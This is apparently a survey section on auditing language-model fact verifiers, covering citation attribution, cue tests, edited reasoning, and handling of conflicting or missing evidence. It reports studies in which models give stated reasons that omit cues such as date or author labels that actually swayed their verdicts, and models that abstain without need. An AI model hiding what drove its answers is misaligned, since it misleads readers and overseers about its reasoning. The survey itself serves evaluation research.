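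Abbas and colleagues also tried small models that check whether a passage supports a statement. The researchers had edited the passages to contradict the answers given from memory, so a competent checker should have caught those answers, but the checkers did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, which would explain a failure on unedited passages. On edited ones, the failure is at least as much evidence that the checkers are weak with numbers and dates.

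### Deleting passages and measuring their influence

Another approach is to delete one passage at a time and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this for a question with ten retrieved documents. The answer cited exactly the documents that human annotators had marked. Yet deleting one of them had little effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is only one example. Like removal in rounds, the method also needs a control that deletes irrelevant text.

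Repeated information can hide a passage's influence, as it can when cited sentences are removed in rounds. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. They took 32 questions that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly and whose answers appeared in more than one place. The model kept its answer on 30 questions when the researchers hid the location that annotators had marked, but on only 17 when they hid every copy they had found. So in 13 cases the answer depended on a fact in the document even though the marked location wasn't necessary. If two places state the same fact, no combination of deletions can show which one the model read.

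Context-attribution methods extend deletion by giving every part of the input a score for its influence on the answer. The best known is ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It works as follows:

1. Split the passages into sentences and delete a random selection of them.
2. Measure how probable the original answer is with what remains.
3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
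4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its score. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which is why it needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. Across three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

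These scores measure influence, so they can expose a sentence that the model misread, which a check for support would miss. Like other deletion tests, they are less useful when the model already knows the answer. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared the scores before and after. The scores from ContextCite and two other deletion methods fell after training. When they used the scores to guess which passages contained material from the training documents, the best method was right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, a model trained on a passage's content can still read the passage, so this doesn't directly test which source it used.

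Abbas and colleagues used their own task to compare how well several methods tell whether a model answered from memory or from the passage. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen memory answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. The labels may partly explain these scores, because they record how a model responded to an edit.

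Their best method averaged 0.79 and needs only two runs. It compares how certain the model is about the disputed number with and without the passages, much like a claim-only test for a single number. But it scored only 0.65 on claims whose facts Qwen2.5-7B had already learned, where the source of the answer is most in doubt. Like ContextCite, it also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Planting words or editing a fact takes one new answer per claim and works on any model.

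### Asking the model what it relied on

Asking the model what it used would take even less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) added a user's suggested answer to each question and told models to end with a line naming the information they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries when it was absent.

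When a suggestion influenced their answer, nine of eleven frontier models mentioned it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 mentioned it in 55% of such cases, but also in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Averaging each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions gives scores of 0.50 to 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50.

Training helped much more than stricter instructions. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, after rewriting the last line of each answer to match what the deletion test had found. The models' scores on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training data has to cover the kind of information being tested. After training only on user suggestions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for reporting its use of tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

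### From question answering to claim verification

None of these planting experiments used a verifier. The limits of support checks and of deletion still apply to verifiers, because they don't depend on the task, but the measured rates may not. These studies give no evidence that a verifier would misplace one citation in eight, or that training it only to return correct labels would leave its citations unchanged, so both need to be tested on verifiers.

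The planting experiment has to change for a verifier. In question answering, the planted words come from a sentence the model wrote, but a verifier may return only a label and a sentence number. The words would then have to come from the claim, and planting them could easily create real evidence. If someone adds "band formed in London" to another sentence about Queen, a verifier could reasonably cite that sentence for the claim that Queen formed in London. The planted words should leave out the detail that decides the claim, as "is a British rock band" leaves out London.

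Refuted claims allow a cleaner test. Suppose the claim is that Queen formed in Manchester, but according to sentence 1 the band formed in London. An auditor could add "band formed in Manchester" to an unrelated sentence. If the verifier still answers "refuted" but now cites the altered sentence instead of sentence 1, partial support can't justify the citation, because the added words favor the opposite verdict. As a control, the auditor could add the same number of irrelevant words in the same place. Verifiers can often cite several sentences, so the auditor should count cases where the altered sentence is cited alongside sentence 1 separately from cases where it replaces sentence 1.

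Edits and deletions need less adaptation, but a label is much more likely than a date to stay the same by coincidence. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had models decide whether a contract contained a stated obligation, then replaced that obligation with an unrelated one and asked again. The verdict changed in only 43.3% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. They present this as a sign that verdicts depend weakly on the obligation the model names. But the correct answers to the original questions were half "yes" and half "no". If most of the replacement obligations were absent from the contracts, even a perfect model would have changed only about half of its verdicts. An auditor should therefore use edits that change the correct label.

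The best claims for testing a verifier's citations are those it abstained on in the claim-only test, because it probably couldn't have answered them from memory. If the verifier then cites a different passage for one of these claims but gives the same verdict, the problem is most likely in how it chooses citations, and the verdict may still rest on the evidence.

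## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the verdict

An auditor can test a verifier's written reasons by changing a label on the evidence that shouldn't matter, such as its author or date, and asking for the verdict again. Wallat and colleagues used a similar method to test citations. If changing the label changes the verdict but the written reasons mention only the passages' content, they omit something that helped produce the verdict.

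Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models rationalize answers caused by a hidden bias in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length also follow hints without mentioning them. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues corrupted models' reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

### The cue test

For a verifier, the test could run like this:

1. Supply a claim with two passages that disagree, labeled "written in 2025" and "written in 1950", and ask for a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" with reasons.
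2. Swap the labels and ask again, with nothing else changed.
3. Compare the verdicts, and check whether the reasons mention the dates.

The verdict shift rate is the change in how often the verifier sides with a given passage when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that refer to the label.

Suppose a verifier judges each of 100 claims twice, once with the supporting passage labeled 2025 and once with it labeled 1950. It answers "supported" 65 times with the 2025 label and 45 times with the 1950 label, so the shift is 20 percentage points. If 10 of its 200 explanations mention a date, the acknowledgment rate is 5%.

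Like the gain from evidence, the shift is a net figure, so it can be small even when many verdicts change in opposite directions. A net figure is useful here because verdicts also change for no good reason, and those changes tend to cancel out. When Sadhu and colleagues only reworded a question about human-rights cases, 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model.

A worse problem is that the acknowledgment rate counts every explanation, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. All 10 mentions in the example could belong to claims whose verdict stayed the same. The share of changed verdicts whose explanations mention the label would be more useful.

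### Results for judges of answers, stories and summaries

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran the test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models chose the better of two answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (the ELI5 dataset), or the better of two short stories from the LitBench dataset, with 100 pairs of each. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the ELI5 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but in only 42 when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. GPT-4o also favored stories labeled as written by a human over those labeled as written by a language model by 16 points, and Gemini did so by 22. Neither model mentioned the labels in any of its explanations.

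With 100 pairs, some of the smaller shifts may be chance, but a 30-point shift almost certainly isn't. The judges' complete failure to acknowledge the labels is harder to interpret. The prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, which left little room for a remark about dates. It also had them give the verdict before the reason. GPT-4o writes from left to right without thinking first, so its explanations came too late to influence its verdicts, just as citations from a separate search step do. Still, a reader couldn't have learned about the labels' effect from the explanations.

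*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the story results for date labels (2025 versus 1950) and education labels ("educated" versus "uneducated"). Shifts are in percentage points, and the other columns give the share of explanations that mention the label.

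| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

For the ELI5 answers, 76% of Qwen's explanations and 58% of Gemma's mentioned education, so "never admits" is too strong there. But mentioning a label doesn't show that it affected the choice. The author's ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen's ELI5 explanations, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any model, and no explanation mentioned them.

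These models are old, but most of the frontier models Zhou and colleagues tested also seldom mentioned a user's suggestion when it had changed their answer.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) also looked at whether labels change the explanation when the verdict stays the same. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. They saw no labels, labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program, the same labels swapped, or a meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, they judged under swapped labels and then saw the original ones. Most experiments used two paraphrases of one summary, so there was no good reason to prefer either.

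In the fifth condition, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the original labels. A prompt that made them quote evidence before scoring cut this to between 5% and 22%. But with that prompt, they also declared most comparisons without labels a tie, which left less to revise.

The other results are less convincing. A model that follows labels should shift its verdicts toward whichever summary the label favors, even when the labels are swapped. All the shifts went that way with the original labels, but almost none did with the swapped labels.

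Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 when the verdict stayed the same, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. By their formula, an average that high would require a cosine similarity of about −0.5 between explanations, which is rare for two texts about the same summaries. These figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. When they padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident, explanations for unchanged verdicts drifted by only 0.08 to 0.28. Either labels change explanations far more than style does, or the two sets of figures aren't on the same scale.

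Even deciding whether a text acknowledges a cue is difficult. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same reasoning texts with three classifiers and got acknowledgment rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Some classifiers accept any mention of the cue, while others require the text to indicate that the answer depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports two of the same rates but describes the rankings as stable.

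All three cue experiments tested models that judge quality, not models that verify claims. Labels may have less influence on claim verifiers, because the evidence usually settles whether a claim is correct. The results give this slight support, since the average shift was 18 points on factual answers and 23 on stories. An auditor would have to run the test on the specific verifier being audited.

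### When a label deserves weight

A model is sometimes right to let a label change its verdict. On a truth-seeking task, it is reasonable to trust an expert over an unknown author, or a scientific explanation from 2025 over one from 1950. Dates can also matter on an evidence-only task, for example when the claim is about who holds an office now.

A model can also be wrong to ignore a label. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' records of past accuracy. GPT-6 Sol always recognized which source had the better record, and the swap shifted its choices by 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B recognized the better source 99.5% of the time, but its choices didn't shift at all. Claude Opus 4.7's choices shifted by 33.0 points and GPT-5.4's by 6.3. The scenarios have no single right answer, but if the task were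 to find the truth, Qwen3.8-27B's choices would be the hardest to defend because they disregarded the records.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't use memory to choose between them. They generally preferred facts attributed to governments and newspapers over facts attributed to individuals, but repeating the less credible source's information, which adds no evidence, could reverse that preference.

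A shift therefore counts as an error only if the label is irrelevant under the task's rules, as an author's gender would be. Either way, the verifier should acknowledge the label's influence. If it discounts a passage because of the source, readers need to know this to judge whether the discount was fair.

### Whether omitting a cue makes reasons unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused unfaithful reasons with incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, so any short description of it has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint may still describe steps that led to the answer.

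They first reproduced the usual result. Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to an answer they hadn't chosen. The hint was a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, a piece of metadata, or black squares marking the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava then tested the reasoning that had omitted the hint. Replacing all of it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had affected those answers. They also trained the models to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

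Next they generated 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was the professor's remark, the formula's value rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the value hardly rose.

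Their last method separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let P be the probability of the hinted answer, and call the reasoning "old" if the model wrote it without the hint and "new" if it wrote it with the hint. Then

direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

If P is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.40 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. When the hint was the professor's remark, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and question set, even though the new reasoning never mentioned the professor. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the reasoning, which couldn't happen if the reasoning were only an afterthought.

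There are good replies to some of this. If a model mentions a hint in 10% of its samples, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries is about 81%, but a user reads only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random mentions would make the rate grow similarly for all hints. But this isn't true if the starting rates are very different, because the rate for a hint mentioned in one sample out of a thousand would still look flat after 16 tries. Their detector was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, but the results of the first two tests held when they kept only texts without any of the hint's words. In many settings, replacing the text with three dots had no measurable effect on the answer for most of the texts that omitted the hint.

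The indirect effect is more persuasive, but there is still reason to run a cue test. Suppose a verifier sees a 1950 label on a passage, looks harder for faults, finds some and rejects the passage. The faults may have led to the verdict, but a reader who sees only the faults can't know that the verifier would have excused them under a 2025 label.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) motivates its method with the harder case for Zaman and Srivastava, in which a hint changes the answer but the reasoning stays nearly the same. Reasoning that hardly changed can't explain why the answer did. An auditor should therefore compare the reasons under both labelings as well as search them for the label. Reasons that changed along with the verdict may have contributed to it, even if they are incomplete.

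A separate question is whether reasons help a reader catch errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to math problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time without the model's justification and 80.9% of the time with it. In a larger test with models as readers, more accurate models tended to write justifications that helped less in telling right answers from wrong ones.

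### Editing the reasons

An auditor can also change the reasons without changing the claim or evidence. This works only if the verifier writes its reasons before its verdict and the auditor can make the verifier continue from edited text. Suppose the reasons for the Queen claim are "Sentence 1 says the band formed in London, which matches the claim." Before asking for the verdict, the auditor can cut this off after "Sentence 1", replace it with three dots, or change "London" to "Manchester" and "matches" to "contradicts".

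If the verdict stays "supported", the stated reasons may not have driven it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. In its experiments, a model's internal activity before it began reasoning predicted its final answer, and altering that activity changed the answer. The model then sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer.

But a verifier still has access to the evidence, so it can reread sentence 1 and reach the same verdict, or correct the planted error. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful if it corrects a planted error openly and unfaithful if it does so silently. The verdict may also stay the same because the edit missed the part of the reasoning that mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as conclusive, since a model's output varies between runs.

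A useful control is to ask the verifier for its verdict without reasons. If the verdict is the same, the reasons weren't necessary for it, and finding that it also stays the same after the reasons are edited adds little. It is better to concentrate on claims where writing reasons changes the verdict.

If the verdict changes, the result is also ambiguous. It shows that the verifier can follow text inserted into its output, but that text may be unlike anything the verifier would have written.

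Devasier (2026) ran tests of this kind on claim verification in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, giving LLaDA-8B claims from AVeriTeC with their gold evidence. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in its whole output gradually instead of writing from left to right. It usually settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before the reasons were complete, even when the prompt asked for reasons first.

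Devasier then fixed a wrong verdict in the model's output and let the model write the accompanying reasons. In 56% of cases the model rationalized the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic but sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44% it gave reasons for the correct verdict, contradicting the one in its output.

When the model chose a verdict with these reasons already in place and telltale words like "true" hidden, its accuracy was 57.3%. With the reasons AVeriTeC's annotators wrote, it was 97.1%. The verdict clearly responds to the reasons, but annotators write theirs to explain the correct verdict, so part of the high score only reflects reading comprehension.

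When the model had to write more before stating its verdict, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in its reasons overrode verdicts that had been right. A model can therefore form a verdict early and still have it changed by the reasons it writes afterwards. These results come from single runs of one unusual model, so they are weak evidence about ordinary verifiers.

### Changing the facts that the reasons name

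An auditor can also use the stated reasons to choose which part of the evidence to edit. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) defines such a test for systems that match patients to clinical trials. If a system's stated reason for rejecting a patient is that the trial requires stage IV cancer, then changing the record to stage IV should reverse the decision. The pivotal flip rate is the share of decisions that reverse, and calculating it requires no human labels.

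To test a verifier, the auditor would change the fact described as decisive in its stated reasons, after checking that the change alters the correct verdict. If the verifier's verdict stays the same, the stated reason wasn't necessary for it, though another passage may have been enough by itself.

The edit has to change the fact itself, not just its name. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", models changed their choice of legal holding at most 21.7% of the time. But the surrounding text was still there, and a case's name rarely determines what the court held, so most of the unchanged answers may have been justified.

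The method in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) can find influences that the stated reasons leave out. It changes each factor in a question, measures the effect on the answer, and compares that effect with how often the explanations mention the factor. On one medical question, an older Claude model's explanations often left out the patient's living conditions and medical history, which had the largest effects, but always mentioned the physical examination, which had almost none. Unlike the cue test, this method needs no planted label, so it can reveal influences an auditor wouldn't have thought to plant.

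## Testing cases the evidence does not settle

Most of the tests so far use claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, but a verifier also has to handle claims that its evidence doesn't settle. The evidence may be missing, as when a document about Queen doesn't state where the band formed, or it may conflict, as when one good source gives London and another gives Manchester. In either case, the evidence doesn't justify an answer of "supported" or "refuted".

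The two faults have different cures. If evidence is missing, a better search may find it, and a directional verdict may then be right. If the verifier had both sides in front of it and went with one, more searching can't correct the mistake, because nothing was missing. (A further source might resolve the disagreement, for example by showing that one side is out of date, but the verifier still has to notice that there is a disagreement.)

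A wider search can make a model worse at recognizing that evidence is missing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B on the same claims with small collections of annotated evidence and then with all of Wikipedia. On FEVER claims labeled "not enough evidence", it got 24 of 34 right with the small collection and 6 of 34 with Wikipedia. On FEVER 2.0, a set of claims written to mislead verifiers, it fell from 25 of 31 to 8. In nearly all the new errors, the model judged the claim supported or refuted. The small collections often held nothing about the claim's subject, while Wikipedia supplied related pages, and the model based its verdicts on those. Some of those verdicts may have been justified, since FEVER's annotators missed some good evidence.

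### Taking a side when the evidence conflicts

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how verifiers handle conflicting evidence. It gave them 285 AVeriTeC claims, 150 of which annotators had labeled as conflicting. The verifiers could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". Xu calls an answer of "supported" or "refuted" on a conflicting claim a cherry-pick override. Each claim came with its gold evidence, so a poor search can't explain these verdicts.

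By majority vote, a panel of three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) took a side on 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. One was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refuted this for healthy people, but it also included a warning that prolonged use of N-95 masks could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

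Xu then tested four newer models one at a time. The table shows how often each took a side, in percent.

| Verifier | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, not enough evidence | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 8.6 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 | 28.6 | 24.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 36.0 |

For a control set, VitaminC-Mixed, Xu created conflicts by joining a supporting and a refuting sentence from VitaminC. The model that did worst on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims, gpt-oss-120b, did best on these, so the models rank differently on the two datasets. The artificial conflicts are also weaker tests because many of the paired sentences come from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia page, and siding with the newer one may be correct if the text shows which is newer.

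The middle column, though based on only 35 claims, suggests that models also take sides when evidence is insufficient. On VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four models did so even more often than when evidence conflicted. A low override rate doesn't prove good judgment. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate on AVeriTeC, but it also wrongly answered "conflicting" on 18% of the claims with one-sided evidence, more than any other model.

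Small differences between models mean little here. When a different company hosted gpt-oss-120b, with the same prompt and claims, 22% of its verdicts changed and its override rate was 38.8% instead of 48.3%.

### Seeing a conflict without acting on it

A verifier might override a conflict in the evidence because it failed to detect the conflict. To test this, Xu showed each model the claim and evidence again in a fresh context, without its earlier verdict or any mention of labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quoted passage for each.

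GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question. As a validity condition, Xu had required in advance that a model recognize at least 70% of the conflicts it had itself reported as verdicts. The two open models failed this condition, and Xu drew no conclusion about them.

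However, the question directs attention to conflict, so a model might find one only because it was asked. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list along with the evidence and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so for 23 of 33. The median number of opposing items was two.

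These results make it hard to argue that the models had simply misread the evidence. They don't show that every such verdict was unreasonable, because a person can list two weak objections to a claim and still be right to accept it. They also don't show that the model was aware of the conflict when it gave its original verdict. Xu looked for signs of this in the probabilities gpt-oss-120b assigned to each possible verdict, but the model wrote its reasons first and then gave its chosen label a probability of almost exactly 1. In all 57 overrides in that run, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely continuations.

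### What each repair left behind

Xu also tried the usual remedies on the three-model panel. The last column gives accuracy on the 100 claims whose evidence points one way.

| Method | Took a side on conflicting claims | Right on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, without "conflicting" | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| Side taken only if no model answers "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |
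| Side taken only at average confidence of 0.90 or more | 10.7% | 65% |
| Structural check | 10.0% | 65% |
| Structural check and confidence threshold | 6.0% | 56% |

Adding the fourth label made by far the largest difference, but the panel then answered "conflicting" on 17 of the 100 one-sided claims. Majority voting caused 13 of the 27 remaining overrides that had complete votes, because two models outvoted one that had declined to take a side. In the other 14, all three models agreed on the wrong answer, so counting their votes differently would not have helped.

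Withholding verdicts that fall below a confidence threshold, known as selective prediction, works only to the extent that wrong verdicts come with lower confidence. It fails here because the panel was almost as confident in its overrides (0.902 on average) as in its correct directional verdicts (0.933).

In the structural check, another model splits the claim into parts and decides whether the evidence on any part is mixed. If so, the system changes a directional verdict to "conflicting". The check flagged 13 of the 28 overrides, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. One of those 21 claims was that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a grueling fitness regime. The evidence supported the claim, but the check found a conflict over a minor detail.

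The trade-off looks worse on a realistic mix of claims. More than half of the claims in Xu's sample are conflicting, but only 38 of the 500 in AVeriTeC's development set are, while 427 are supported or refuted. If the rates in the table held there, letting any one model block a directional verdict would prevent about 3 overrides and lose about 47 correct verdicts. This might be worthwhile where an unwarranted accusation of falsehood does serious harm, but for most uses it would not be.

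Three of the four newer models did better when they listed the evidence first. GPT-5.6 Terra's overrides fell from 44 to 27, but it also answered "conflicting" on 11 more one-sided claims, so much of the gain came from using that label more freely. Claude Sonnet 5 had 12 fewer overrides and answered "conflicting" on 3 more one-sided claims. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable increase in such errors. It had 14 fewer overrides, though it still took a side on 39% of the conflicting claims. Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

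The wording of the prompt mattered more than any of this. Xu's standard prompt lists four situations that call for "conflicting", gives three examples and forbids reducing a mixed case to "refuted". When the prompt gave only a brief definition of each label, all four models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Xu therefore treats the main results as a lower bound. Xu also writes that the standard prompt produced fewer false conflicts, but the published differences imply 2 to 15 more per 100 one-sided claims, depending on the model. The trade-off is still good on Xu's sample, where the standard prompt prevented 23 to 57 overrides per model.

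### What counts as sufficient evidence

Testing a verifier on missing evidence requires a definition of "enough" evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if someone could give a definite, plausible answer from the information in it. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory information also makes a context insufficient, unless something in the context resolves the contradiction. This definition therefore groups missing evidence with conflicting evidence, while AVeriTeC separates them.

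The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so an auditor can apply it without knowing whether a claim is true. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched human labels for whether the evidence was sufficient in 93% of 115 test cases.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of these correct answers to the models already knew the facts. In other cases, the question had only two possible answers, or the model combined one step of reasoning from the context with another from memory. As in the claim-only test, an evidence-only task should count such answers as errors even when they are true.

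Supplying documents also made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on only 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop was appropriate, because many of the documents contained the answer. But all the models gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents did not contain enough information.

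Later work suggests that small models can recognize an absence of evidence if the prompt tells them to abstain. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different passages. With the instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the passages lacked the answer. When Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

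Setiawan counts all of those answers as failures to abstain. But the prompt instructed the models to answer only from the passages, so repeating the planted answer was correct. The failures were the roughly one-third of answers that matched neither the passage nor the truth. Making the models abstain when their memory disagreed with the passage cut the answer rate to 13.3%, but it also made them abstain on half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good evidence.

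A verifier can also count a claim as refuted when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, and published prompts differ on whether this is a mistake. The prompt in *ClaimCheck* (2025) defines a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, instead separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it does not settle. They had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Only 1.2% were refuted, but the evidence was insufficient for 30.5%. Under ClaimCheck's rule, nearly a third of the claims could have counted as refuted.

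### Abstaining when the evidence is enough

A verifier that always answers "not enough evidence" would pass all of these tests, so an auditor also has to measure how often it abstains without good reason. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in a benchmark for models that grade answers. The grader chooses between a refusal and an answer. The refusal is right for one set of questions and wrong for another, so a grader that always prefers refusals gets the second set wrong.

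Pavlíček and colleagues examined why their system abstained unnecessarily. With the small collections of annotated evidence, the system returned "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that the annotators had labeled supported or refuted. The model had received the complete gold evidence for 33 of these claims. It abstained on 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it answered "supported" or "refuted", but an automatic check then changed the verdict.

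Some of the checks were faulty. One applied extra scrutiny to claims that report what someone said, and it wrongly included "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misread "states" as a verb. Other checks caught a real inconsistency but couldn't repair it. In five cases, the model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted but gave the verdict "supported". The system changed this verdict to "not enough evidence" instead of "refuted".

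The model's own abstentions are harder to classify. In some, it failed to take a simple step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. In others, it was stricter than the annotators. For example, one claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators labeled the claim refuted, but a film can belong to both genres. Pavlíček and colleagues say that whether the stricter standard is wrong depends on the labeling policy.

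Larger models don't necessarily abstain less. When ten models read identical evidence for 215 supported or refuted claims, they ended with "not enough evidence" on 8% to 38% of them, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest rate. Some of these abstentions may have been right, because nobody checked whether the evidence was complete. Pavlíček and colleagues' other study used 300 AVeriTeC claims with annotated evidence. In it, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 abstained on 151 claims and the 9-billion version on 93. When the larger model judged a claim supported or refuted, it was right more often than the smaller one (81% against 75%), but it got 30 fewer claims right overall. Its caution did help when the researchers withheld the evidence, because it then gave such verdicts about half as often as the smaller model.

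Models that are sensitive to conflicting evidence may also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on a single source. But Claude also tended to abstain when the evidence was sufficient.

### Whether the "conflicting" label is reliable

All the override rates depend on the annotators having been right to call the evidence conflicting. AVeriTeC's overall agreement of 0.62 doesn't show that they were, because most of its claims are labelled supported or refuted, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues didn't report agreement for each label. Annotators could have agreed well on those two labels and poorly on the rarer label for conflicting evidence.

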